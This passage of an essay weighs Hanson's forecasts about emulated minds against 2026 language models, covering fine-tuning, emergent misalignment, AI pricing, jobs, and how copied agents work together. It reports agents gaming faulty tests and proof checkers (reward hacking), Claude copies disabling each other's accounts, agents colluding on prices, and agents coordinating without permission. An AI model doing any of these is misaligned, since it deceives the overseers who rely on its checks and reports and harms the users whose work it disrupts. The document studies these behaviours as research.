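The second and fourth rows are strong evidence that the subspace helps cause the behaviour. But the third row shows that it is still hard to turn such a finding into a reliable edit. Removing the same directions from the adjustments made during training had almost no effect, and editing the settings after training also left the bad disposition in place. The study also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, though one might have expected it to dilute the effect.

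Some side effects of fine-tuning are also becoming predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

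Interpretability is still a long way from a readable account of how a model works. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared several misaligned versions of a model by ranking their attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three of the top five locations were the same in every version. Researchers can use the ranking to decide where to look, but they can't tell from it whether the heads do the same job each time, so the study tested that separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the reason for the broad effects as contested.

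The method also requires someone to know what to look for. Researchers found the direction for misalignment by comparing good answers with bad ones, so they must already have noticed the bad ones. They have no equally good way to list the dispositions that nobody has thought to test. With similar tools, Hanson's programmer could find and switch off the part of the financial program that handles refunds, but still couldn't write out the source code.

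### Which forecasts lose their footing

The forecast that copyable minds would be opaque has held up fairly well. Ten years after Hanson's exchange with Smigrodzki, developers are selling minds they can't explain, even though they have perfect records of everything inside them. Hanson deserves some credit, although he wrongly expected opacity to stop people from building such minds.

The idea that copyable minds would allow only limited tweaks has failed for language models. Hanson's forecasts depended on a mind's behaviour staying fixed, and developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal without redesigning its network. His exact words could still be defended, since he said that engineers could not usefully "reorganize" a mind, and fine-tuning doesn't reorganize a network into a better design.

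The forecasts about workers' character fared worst. Hanson expected employers to select people who already had suitable values, and in 1994 he thought investors would look for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values". AI developers instead train models to have the values they want, though the training sometimes has broader effects than they intended. His argument that ageing workers must retire is also weaker, because developers can retrain an old model, as Moonshot did with K3.

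The prediction of a long, stable era also depended on minds that hardly change. If workers' habits last only until the next round of training, a detailed description of them will soon be out of date. Hanson wrote in 1994 that his forecasts might stop applying once people could modify minds substantially. The claims about wages and growth are safer because they need only cheap copies of a capable worker, whatever that worker is like.

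### Would real ems be as easy to change?

Language models are easy to modify partly because engineers can continue the gradient descent that built them. An em would come from a scan, so engineers would have a working mind but not the process that produced it. The brain's learning rules are also among the things scientists understand least.

Engineers could try gradient descent on an em anyway, but it would be difficult. Neurons either fire or stay silent, so small changes often have no effect until one suddenly has a large effect, and engineers would have to approximate the slope that gradient descent follows. They would also have to trace each error back through every earlier step. An em that updates every tenth of a millisecond goes through 10,000 steps in one second of experience. Storing its full two petabytes of memory at each step would take 20 exabytes, or 20 billion gigabytes. Engineers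 could store far less and recalculate the rest, but correcting a bad decision that took the em a week would still be extremely difficult.

Alexander proposed modifying ems by trial and error, which doesn't require a gradient. At estimated 2026 hardware prices, an em running at five times human speed would cost about $8,000 per hour of its work, so a trial on 1,000 copies for one eight-hour day would cost $64 million. But Hanson's scenario begins only when ems are cheap enough to take over the labour market. If an hour of em labour costs $5, the same trial costs $40,000, and a large employer could run one every day.

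The rewards would also be large. A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em* imagined researchers finding a way to run an em on 10 percent less computing power. Every employer in the industry would want the improved em, and the researchers could license it for 5 percent of its wages and still leave employers better off.

An emulation project would also have plenty of researchers. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post on Hanson's blog, Carl Shulman pointed out that such a project could copy its own engineers. He wrote the growth of their knowledge as ds/dt = h × e, where s is the total researcher-years spent on the problem, h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit can run. If 1,000 units each run one researcher, the project gains 1,000 researcher-years every year, and if the researchers learn to run two per unit, it gains 2,000. Shulman was writing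 about making emulation software more efficient, but the same workforce could look for useful changes to the mind itself.

Hanson could reply that most of this work would fail. Random changes to a complex system usually do harm, and an em that performs well for a day might go mad within a year. Broad misalignment gives this reply some support, because a change that achieves its narrow purpose can still damage behaviour that nobody tested. Careful employers would want long trials, though they could run fast ems through a subjective year in much less than a calendar year.

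Ems would probably be harder to change than language models but easier than Hanson assumed. His em era lasts at least a thousand subjective years and has an enormous population with a strong financial interest in better minds. Even if opacity held back the first few generations of researchers, human nature would be very unlikely to remain intact by the end.

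## Has copying pushed the price of mental work down to the cost of hardware?

Hanson's wage forecast depends only on two conditions: a capable worker can be copied cheaply, and rival sellers offer the copies. Several companies now sell language models that can do some kinds of work, so we can test part of the forecast without ems.

### The lawyer who keeps agreeing to be copied

In 1994 Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, so the copy would have the same skills but would have to start over.

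Suppose a lawyer would accept a life on $20 an hour, and contract lawyers earn $100. A copy of her would earn well above her minimum, even if it had to borrow money to buy its own computer and repay the loan. So she agrees to be copied, and agrees again when the next offer comes. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, to $90, then $60, then $30. She refuses only when a new copy could expect no more than $20 an hour after its loan payments.

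Most uploads might refuse to be copied on these terms, but copies of one willing lawyer could fill the whole market. Pay for contract lawyers would fall to about the lowest wage that any competent upload would accept. There would be more lawyers than before, but many of the previous ones would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of the same woman. Hanson thought the same would happen more slowly in trades that no upload had learned, because lenders would pay to train a copy wherever wages were high enough to repay them.

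The essay also gives a reason why pay might stay higher. As with other software, training costs much more than copying, so a family of copies might charge well above the cost of running one more copy to recover the cost of training. It might also decide centrally how many copies to make, so that its members don't undercut one another. A discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, describes a contract that would have this effect. The em's "clan", meaning all the copies of one person, pays for training and marketing and in return takes a fraction of each copy's wages, so a copy can't accept a job that pays bare subsistence.

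### The wage formula

Hanson later put these pieces together in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once factories can make em computers quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs:

W = H + T/N + C

H is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, and N is the number of trained copies. C is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Without a second em, a single seller could charge almost as much as the work is worth to the buyer. As N grows, the training cost per copy, T/N, shrinks towards zero. Hanson estimates in his book that almost all wages end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which allows for T/N and C.

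The formula does not include talent. Hanson argued, in a passage of the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib, that the most skilled ems could be just as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy would disappear. If firms now hire few lawyers compared with janitors because lawyers are expensive, firms in an em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

For a language model, the formula can give the price per hour of work, with N as the total hours the developer sells. In this made-up example, eight GPUs rent for $2 an hour each and serve 20 copies at once, so H is $0.80. Training costs $3 billion, and the developer sells 1.5 billion hours of work (about 170,000 copies running day and night for a year) before replacing the model, so T/N is $2. If a rival needs to expect a profit of $0.40 an hour before it will compete, the price is $3.20, four times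 the cost of the hardware.

With ten times the sales, the training cost per hour (T/N) falls to $0.20 and the price to $1.40, or 1.75 times the hardware cost. With only 10 million hours of sales, training alone adds $300 an hour, and the model can't compete with most people on price. Developers therefore need to sell an enormous number of hours before a model is replaced. Hanson expected a trained em to stay useful for perhaps a few subjective centuries, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol after three months.

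### What AI work costs in 2026

Developers charge by the token, with separate rates for text the model reads, text it writes, and earlier text it rereads from a cache. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the price changes since June. The table applies its figures to an invented programming job in which an agent reads 200,000 new tokens, writes 100,000 and rereads 10 million. Most of the tokens in this kind of work are reread because the agent rereads the whole conversation at every turn.

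| Model and month of the price | Read / write / reread, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $9.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, September | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | $2.40 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $8.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $4.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | $0.17 |
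| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | $0.14 / $0.28 / $0.0028 | $0.08 |

A real comparison would be more complicated, because the models differ in ability and in how many tokens they use for the same job. But the price cuts within each family are large. This job would have cost $17 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. GPT-6.1 Sol, released 26 days later, is a seventh of the price, and Woolf judges it to be about as good.

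Competition explains much of this. Woolf points out that programmers can switch models with a toggle in their software. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to each other's price cuts, and both released cheaper models on 22 September. When OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent in July, its own chart of quality against cost showed that Luna would have been worse value than a DeepSeek model at the old price.

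DeepSeek's models have open weights, so anyone can download them and rent chips to run them. A new seller of an open model has no training cost to recover, so its T/N is zero and its C should be small. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can set the price for everyone without winning much of the market. Hanson similarly told io9 that some ems would let anybody copy them and put them to work.

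Hanson's forecast about talent is half right for language models. A given model costs the same per token whether it drafts a merger agreement or a birthday poem, so users pay no premium for its legal skill. But better models still cost more than worse ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found listed prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. Hanson assumed that an employer could run the best em as cheaply as a mediocre one, but the best language models often need more computing and have fewer rivals.

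### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Estimates of the long-run fall in prices differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* compares GPT-3 in June 2020, at $60 per million tokens, with a much better Google model in February 2025, at $0.10, a 600-fold fall in less than five years. Epoch AI instead tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given level of performance, and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

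These comparisons use the price per token, but newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. But the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were bigger and reasoned for longer.

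The slowest estimated price decline comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of ability built from test scores, then used a regression to estimate how the price of a given ability changed across the whole market, including sellers that nobody would choose for value alone. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. In the first seven months of 2026, it didn't fall at all. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but the token counts behind that result came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

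The period Zhu studied ended just as the price war began. According to figures Woolf takes from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, the average cost per token in the autumn was 43 percent of its April level.

But a falling price is weak evidence for Hanson's forecast, because the forecast concerns the gap between price and cost. If engineers halve the computing a task needs and the price also halves, the gap stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by comparing open models, whose sellers can't charge much above the cost of GPUs, with closed ones. They attribute the largest part of the fall, about a factor of three a year, to better algorithms, and less to cheaper hardware or thinner margins. Anthropic also said Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5.

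### How close is the price to the cost?

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give the best view of the gap at a leading developer. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September. Sacra, a company research firm, calculates that this was 1.72 times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the previous quarter. The figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) give a ratio of 1.82 for the first half of the year.

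These ratios are well inside Hanson's factor of four, but the spending includes computers that train new models, while H covers only those that serve customers. If 60 percent of the third-quarter spending went to serving customers, revenue was 2.9 times the cost of serving them. The ratio would exceed four only if that share were below 43 percent. So the price of Anthropic's work was probably within Hanson's range on average, though individual products may fall outside it.

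A low price doesn't show that mental work has become cheaper to produce if investors are covering part of the cost, as they were for some earlier products. 许, in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*, repeats reports that Microsoft lost more than $20 a month on the average subscriber to its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, and up to $80 on heavy users. In June 2026 Microsoft began charging all subscribers by the token. Anthropic's prices look less subsidized, since it made an operating profit of 15 percent of revenue, excluding share-based pay and charges for a donation programme.

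The forecast about the price of AI work looks right so far. The price is probably no more than a few times the cost of the hardware, and competition among sellers of copyable workers is clearly pushing it down, as Hanson predicted.

Developers' profits are harder to judge against the forecast. The formula implies that sellers recover their training costs plus a modest reward for competing, and Anthropic's results look roughly like that. Including share-based pay and the donation charges, it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash charge on its convertible notes, which had risen in value. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth. But Anthropic blamed the thinner margin mainly on computing bought at short notice and at high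 prices, and with revenue growing 47 percent in the quarter, it was also spending on future customers. The results are therefore consistent with the forecast but only weak evidence for it.

The formula depends on Hanson's assumption that factories could produce hardware quickly, which is easy to overlook but matters when computing is expensive. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that the industry is increasingly selling below cost. That conclusion is too strong as applied to Anthropic, because better software produces more tokens per hour of GPU time. But when sellers compete hard and chips are scarce, much of the money goes to whoever owns the chips.

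Phillips also reports that businesses use far more AI as it gets cheaper, while their spending on it has slowed sharply. When the price per token falls to 43 percent of its old level, usage has to rise to 2.3 times its old level to keep revenue the same.

### Who receives the wage

An em pays for its own upkeep out of its wages, but a language model receives no wage. The customer pays the developer, who pays for the chips, so a language model's "subsistence" is only the developer's running cost.

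An emulated lawyer can refuse to be copied, and she does so once a further copy's life would no longer be worth living. The lowest possible wage for ems therefore includes something for rest and pleasure. With language models, the developer decides how many copies to run, adds more for as long as the extra revenue covers the extra cost, and pays for no leisure. The price of work can fall further with language models than with ems as a result.

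Hanson expected wages to take a larger share of world income, because ems would do nearly all the work and be paid for it. If AI agents did the same work at the same price, the income would instead go to the owners of models and hardware, and the wage share would fall. When competition is strong, buyers of the work also gain through lower prices.

Hanson told io9 that we can't work out from supply and demand whether ems would be slaves or free citizens, and that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. The same argument applies to developers, who can't make much on each copy if rivals push the price down to the cost of running it.

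The bioethicist James Hughes thought ownership was the main issue. Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argued over whether ordinary people would share in the new wealth. Hanson said they could all be better off if they held shares, land or other assets. Hughes replied that most people had little confidence in that, and he wanted governments to pay everyone a basic income. Hanson answered that it wasn't clear who the deserving poor would be, since a tax on uploads would take from workers on subsistence pay and give to richer humans.

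That is a serious problem with ems, but not with language models, unless the models turn out to have interests that count. A tax on AI work would fall on developers, chip owners and their customers, so Hughes's proposal is easier to defend today than in the em economy he was discussing.

### What has happened to human jobs and pay

Hanson expected that most people would be unable to earn a living from their work once ems were cheap. Epoch AI makes the same argument about AI that can fully replace a worker. Such an AI would probably cost less to maintain than a person needs to survive, so competition with it could push human wages below subsistence.

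The price of mental work has not yet fallen to anything like the cost of hardware. The clearest sign of harm is among people starting their careers. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar reports that his work at Stanford with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen found that entry-level hiring had slowed in jobs exposed to AI. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* contrasts this finding with work at Yale's Budget Lab, which doesn't yet see a strong signal.

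Both could be right, since an effect confined to young people in certain jobs is very hard to see in figures for the whole workforce. If those young people make up 2 percent of workers and employers cut their number by a tenth, total employment falls by 0.2 percent, which is too small to tell apart from ordinary changes in the economy. But a slowdown in hiring could have other causes, such as interest rates, and one of the forecasters on the hub doubts that AI caused most of the job losses people attribute to it.

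Forecasters expect larger effects later. The hub lists median forecasts of a 1 percent rise in employment by 2027, a 0.5 percent fall by 2030 and a 4 percent fall by 2035. Forecasters also expect unemployment among new graduates to more than double between 2025 and 2035, but they expect median wages to grow over the same period. A large supply of cheap copies should instead lower the wages of workers who compete with them directly.

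Economists disagree about jobs too. When The Wall Street Journal asked a panel about AI's net effect on jobs, five members expected fewer, eight expected no change and two expected more. Chandar was one of the five, but he was thinking about the next fifty years or so, and his reason was almost the reverse of Hanson's. He expects capital income or government payments to make people rich enough that fewer of them need to work.

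### Why cheap copies have not replaced most workers

Many jobs combine tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly or not at all. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each case, eight on drafting and two on advising the client and checking the draft. If AI does the drafting for almost nothing, each case needs only two hours of her time. If the lower price brings in five times as many cases, lawyers have as much work as before. If it only doubles the number of cases, they have 60 percent less. Either way, her hourly pay doesn't fall to the price of AI drafting, because each case still needs her two hours.

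Economists call such tasks complements, because cheaper drafting makes the remaining hours more productive. Chandar calls them "weak links" and thinks they explain why wages have risen through centuries of automation.

Someone also has to review the AI's work. METR's time horizons describe tasks that a model completes half the time, and an employer usually can't tell which attempts succeeded without checking. If the programming job in the table needs an hour of review at $100, the September price cut reduces its total cost by only about 6 percent, from $109 to $102.40.

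Poor output sometimes costs far more than the tokens. 许 cites figures on 2,444 firms from Entelligence.AI, a business-data company. Of each dollar these firms spent on AI tokens, 18 cents produced something that reached users, while 44 cents went on fixing bugs the AI had introduced, 27 on rework and 11 on friction in review. The figures come from a vendor and should be treated with caution, but if they are even roughly right, the useful work cost more than five times its listed price.

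Adoption takes time as well. Metaculus reports that only 15 percent of workers used AI daily in May 2026. One Metaculus forecaster notes that photo-processing jobs took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had made the technology nearly obsolete. Hanson allowed for such delays in his 1994 essay. He wrote that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and that early uploads without ordinary bodies could displace only a limited number of workers.

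These explanations suggest that human pay could hold up for years and then drop suddenly. In our example, AI that also learned to advise clients and check its own drafts would do all ten hours of the case, and the lawyer would have to match its price. Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* has this pattern. At first, computers do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise along with computer productivity. Eventually computers take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices do.

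The forecast about human wages can't be judged yet, because it depends on AI being able to replace the whole worker. Epoch's tests are separate evidence that AI can't yet do this, since no model met the standard for an employee on any task. The forecast will have failed if models start to pass such tests across whole jobs and cost no more than people, with review included, but pay in those jobs stays unchanged for several years.

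## Do copies of AI agents work together as emulated copies were expected to?

Cheap copying changes how people organise work as well as what they pay for it. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a plumber who thinks he works only two hours a day. Every morning someone makes a thousand copies of him, and each copy does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and that one has the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of leisure, but each day the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing for at most 22 hours of free time.

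The talk also described a software developer who designs the main parts of a large system, then splits into one copy for each part. Those copies split again to write smaller pieces. As they finish, most of them end, until one developer is left to test the whole system.

This way of working would be hard on friendships. If you and a friend both have fifty copies, it isn't clear who should invite whom to a party. Hanson's solution was to copy whole teams of a hundred or a thousand ems, including their friends and lovers. Each team would start together and later end or retire together, and would usually have only one copy of any person.

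Hanson expected copies of the same person to meet less often but to trust one another more than people now trust their families or identical twins. In 1994 he had been less sure, writing that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly, and that a member of a million-copy family might try hard to be different.

### How an agent starts and discards its helpers

Anthropic's research tool, which the company described in June 2025, is a well-documented example of short-lived copies at work. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains that when a user asks a question, a lead agent makes a plan and launches several sub-agents that search at the same time. Willison's blog post about the system, *Anthropic* (2025), notes that Anthropic's programming tool was already starting sub-agents through a tool call, which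 means the lead agent requests a helper in much the same way as it requests a web search.

Suppose a user wants to compare heat-pump subsidies in five countries. The lead agent writes instructions for each country, and the software starts a new instance of a model, called a sub-agent, for each one. A sub-agent might read forty pages and send back half a page of findings. The software then discards the sub-agent. The lead agent combines the five reports without having read most of the pages.

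ZenML, a machine-learning software company, says that in Anthropic's internal tests, a team of agents using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did 90.2 percent better on research tasks than a single Opus 4 agent. It also says the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* adds that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. The method works only when a task divides into independent parts.

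Token use accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, and a single agent allowed the same number might have performed closer to the team's level.

Hanson's forecast that short-lived copies would do most of the work looks right for AI agents. Even an ordinary conversation with a language model starts from the same saved model and leaves it unchanged. Teams that begin and end together are also common, since each research question gets its own team. But these teams end because the task is over, rather than to protect friendships. They also often include several copies of the same model, which Hanson expected employers to avoid.

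Hanson thought using spurs would save money but lose whatever they might have learned. Anthropic's sub-agents cost more, but they give faster, better answers. Ending them loses little, because they would not have learned anything lasting.

A spur would also know everything the original em knew that morning, while a sub-agent usually knows only what its instructions contain. If the lead agent doesn't mention that the user cares only about rural homes, the sub-agent has no memory of it. An operator can get closer to a spur by copying an agent along with its full record. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that passing on that much context takes about as much work as acting on it.

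### When the copies have no boss

The same Anthropic study tested groups of agents that had to organise themselves. In one experiment, 45 agents got a shared forum and identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built their own tools and began to specialise. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

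That is about three times as many flaws per token, but the comparison overstates the group's advantage because roughly half of its finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the parts that both searched, Anthropic judged the cost per flaw to be comparable. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so together they found far more flaws than either did alone.

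Agents did worse when their work had to fit together. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game. In the largest groups, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by each keeping mostly to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

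Hanson imagined a software developer whose copies would all remember designing the system before they split up. Anthropic's agents had no such shared plan, so this isn't quite a test of his scenario. They did have the same habits, which sometimes made things worse. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

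Splitting a problem among copies can also lose information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups using other models only 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups often fail in the same way, by discussing what everyone already knows.

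Agents coordinated easily when they were selling things. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents that could message each other privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a private channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching public listings. Hanson's clans would need to avoid undercutting each other in a similar way to keep their wages above the cost of hardware, though their customers would pay more as a result.

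### Shulman's superorganism

Carl Shulman thought that copies could cooperate far more closely than this. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Shulman started from the fact that people work much better at some times than at others. An employer could save an em's state when it was rested and alert, run a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy before it tired. He thought this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

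The same method would keep the group loyal. Its leaders could test a saved em thoroughly, including in staged situations, and then use only copies of it. Experience might change a copy's values, so they would replace it with a fresh one before that happened.

Shulman expected competition to favor superorganisms. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid individual ems for computers. It could also take risks that individual ems would refuse. Suppose a surprise attack would win a war, but retaliation would destroy 90 percent of the attackers. Individual ems would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would treat the losses as routine deletions and replace the copies once it had built new hardware.

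Ems would not need very unusual beliefs to accept deletion. Shulman cited a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other ems might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. The abstract of Shulman's January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, made the argument about intelligent software in general, so it also covers language models.

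Hanson disagreed in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly. In nature and business, loyalty is enforced within a body or a firm, but much less on larger scales. A group that used only brief copies of one central em would also innovate less, because copies that had adapted to different jobs could not easily merge what they had learned. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep living.

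Language models already meet Shulman's condition about deletion, since operators end copies whenever they like. Every new copy also starts from the same tested state. But the copies get most of their aims from whoever instructs them, and those instructions may conflict.

In a test, Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

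Three ems copied from one loyal employee might have handled this better, because they would share memories and loyalties as well as a temperament. Still, the experiment supports Hanson's point that similar minds don't coordinate automatically. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents used something like his contracts. They agreed to hold a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers withdrew. This ended the conflict, but the losers had to abandon the tasks their users had given them.

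### Cheating that spreads between copies

Members of a clan of ems would have good reason to trust each other, since each knows what it would do in another's place. But that helps only if copies behave the same way in different circumstances. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how much an agent's honesty depends on what its teammates do.

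Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, as if a test of addition expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code would fail that test, so an honest agent could either submit it anyway or report the fault. A cheat would write code that gave the wrong answer just for that test, which the instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could also read a file of their teammates' submissions, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments.

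| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

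The agents may have copied the cheat partly because the label looked like permission. Vaid found that one sentence saying code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without any example to copy. The example also showed the agents who saw it a method that worked, which would explain why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

That reviewer was another copy of Luna, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So the same model recognised almost all the cheating as a reviewer but still cheated as a programmer. An em who trusted its clan because "I would never do that" could also be wrong if its copies were in a situation it had never faced.

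Using copies to check one another is similarly risky because they may miss the same faults. Suppose a reviewer misses one fault in ten. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. If they always make the same mistakes, three reviewers are no better than one. Copies of a model probably fall somewhere in between, and Luna's success as a reviewer suggests that giving them different roles helps.

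The choice of model matters as well. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A team of copies of such a model would benefit from being alike. Copies can trust each other only as far as the model behaves well in the situation they all face, so someone has to test it in that situation, including when it can see bad examples.

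Vaid's results are also relevant to Shulman's plan to replace copies before their values change. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Replacing the agent removed most of the effect, as Shulman would have expected. But a fresh copy that reads a shared file containing an accepted cheat will probably cheat too, so the operator also has to clean up the file.

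Something similar happened in a less controlled setting at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered how to change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that the checking program would accept a trivial proof. The system automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents warned others or filed complaints, tbreak reports, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

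Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports a similar problem outside such experiments, in a security incident where OpenAI agents coordinated without permission. According to Anderson, OpenAI partly blames training that taught the agents to act as sub-agents and defer to others.

Hanson's forecast of strong trust within clans therefore has mixed support. Agents readily rely on each other's work, but the experiments don't show that they do so because they are copies. Luna copied a cheat in all 84 cases when the file attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the file presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt. If agents trusted other copies because they recognised themselves in them, we would expect them to trust their own work at least as much.

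### Who decides how many copies to make

In Hanson's 1994 essay, the few people who agree to be copied for low pay soon make up most of the population, so their values become typical. An upload that disliked being copied would be outnumbered. One that made copies just for company would multiply at first and then run short of money. Selection would also favour uploads that didn't mind their copies ending.

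Developers and customers decide how many copies of a language model run, without asking the model for consent. Its attitude to being copied or deleted therefore affects the number of copies only if that attitude affects its work.

Selection therefore acts on what buyers notice. Suppose two equally capable models cost the same, but one tells customers when their plans are bad and the other flatters them. If customers prefer flattery, there will be more copies of the flatterer, regardless of what either model would choose. Employers would also select ems for usefulness, but an em with the right to refuse could limit how they used it.

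Hanson said in his 2012 talk that most of his forecasts would hold whether ems were free, in debt or enslaved. This seems right for his forecasts of short-lived copies and copied teams, which have appeared without anyone's consent. It isn't right for his forecast about values, which depends on the copies' own choices.

### Stolen minds

Hanson expected most ems to fear "mind theft", which could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. In his 1994 essay, he imagined pirates turning one stolen copy into millions of hidden slaves. To prevent this, some uploads might keep their brains in skulls rigged to self-destruct, and avoid travelling as data. By 2012 he was also stressing that a thief could use your copy to compete with you, undercutting your investment in training. Shulman thought the temptation to steal emulations would be greater than for any existing software,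 because businesses would spend such a large share of their money on emulated labour.

For a language model, the closest equivalent is theft of its weights, the file of settings needed to run it. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, soon after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In the largest recent cases, rivals have instead used distillation, training their own models on answers collected from the original model.

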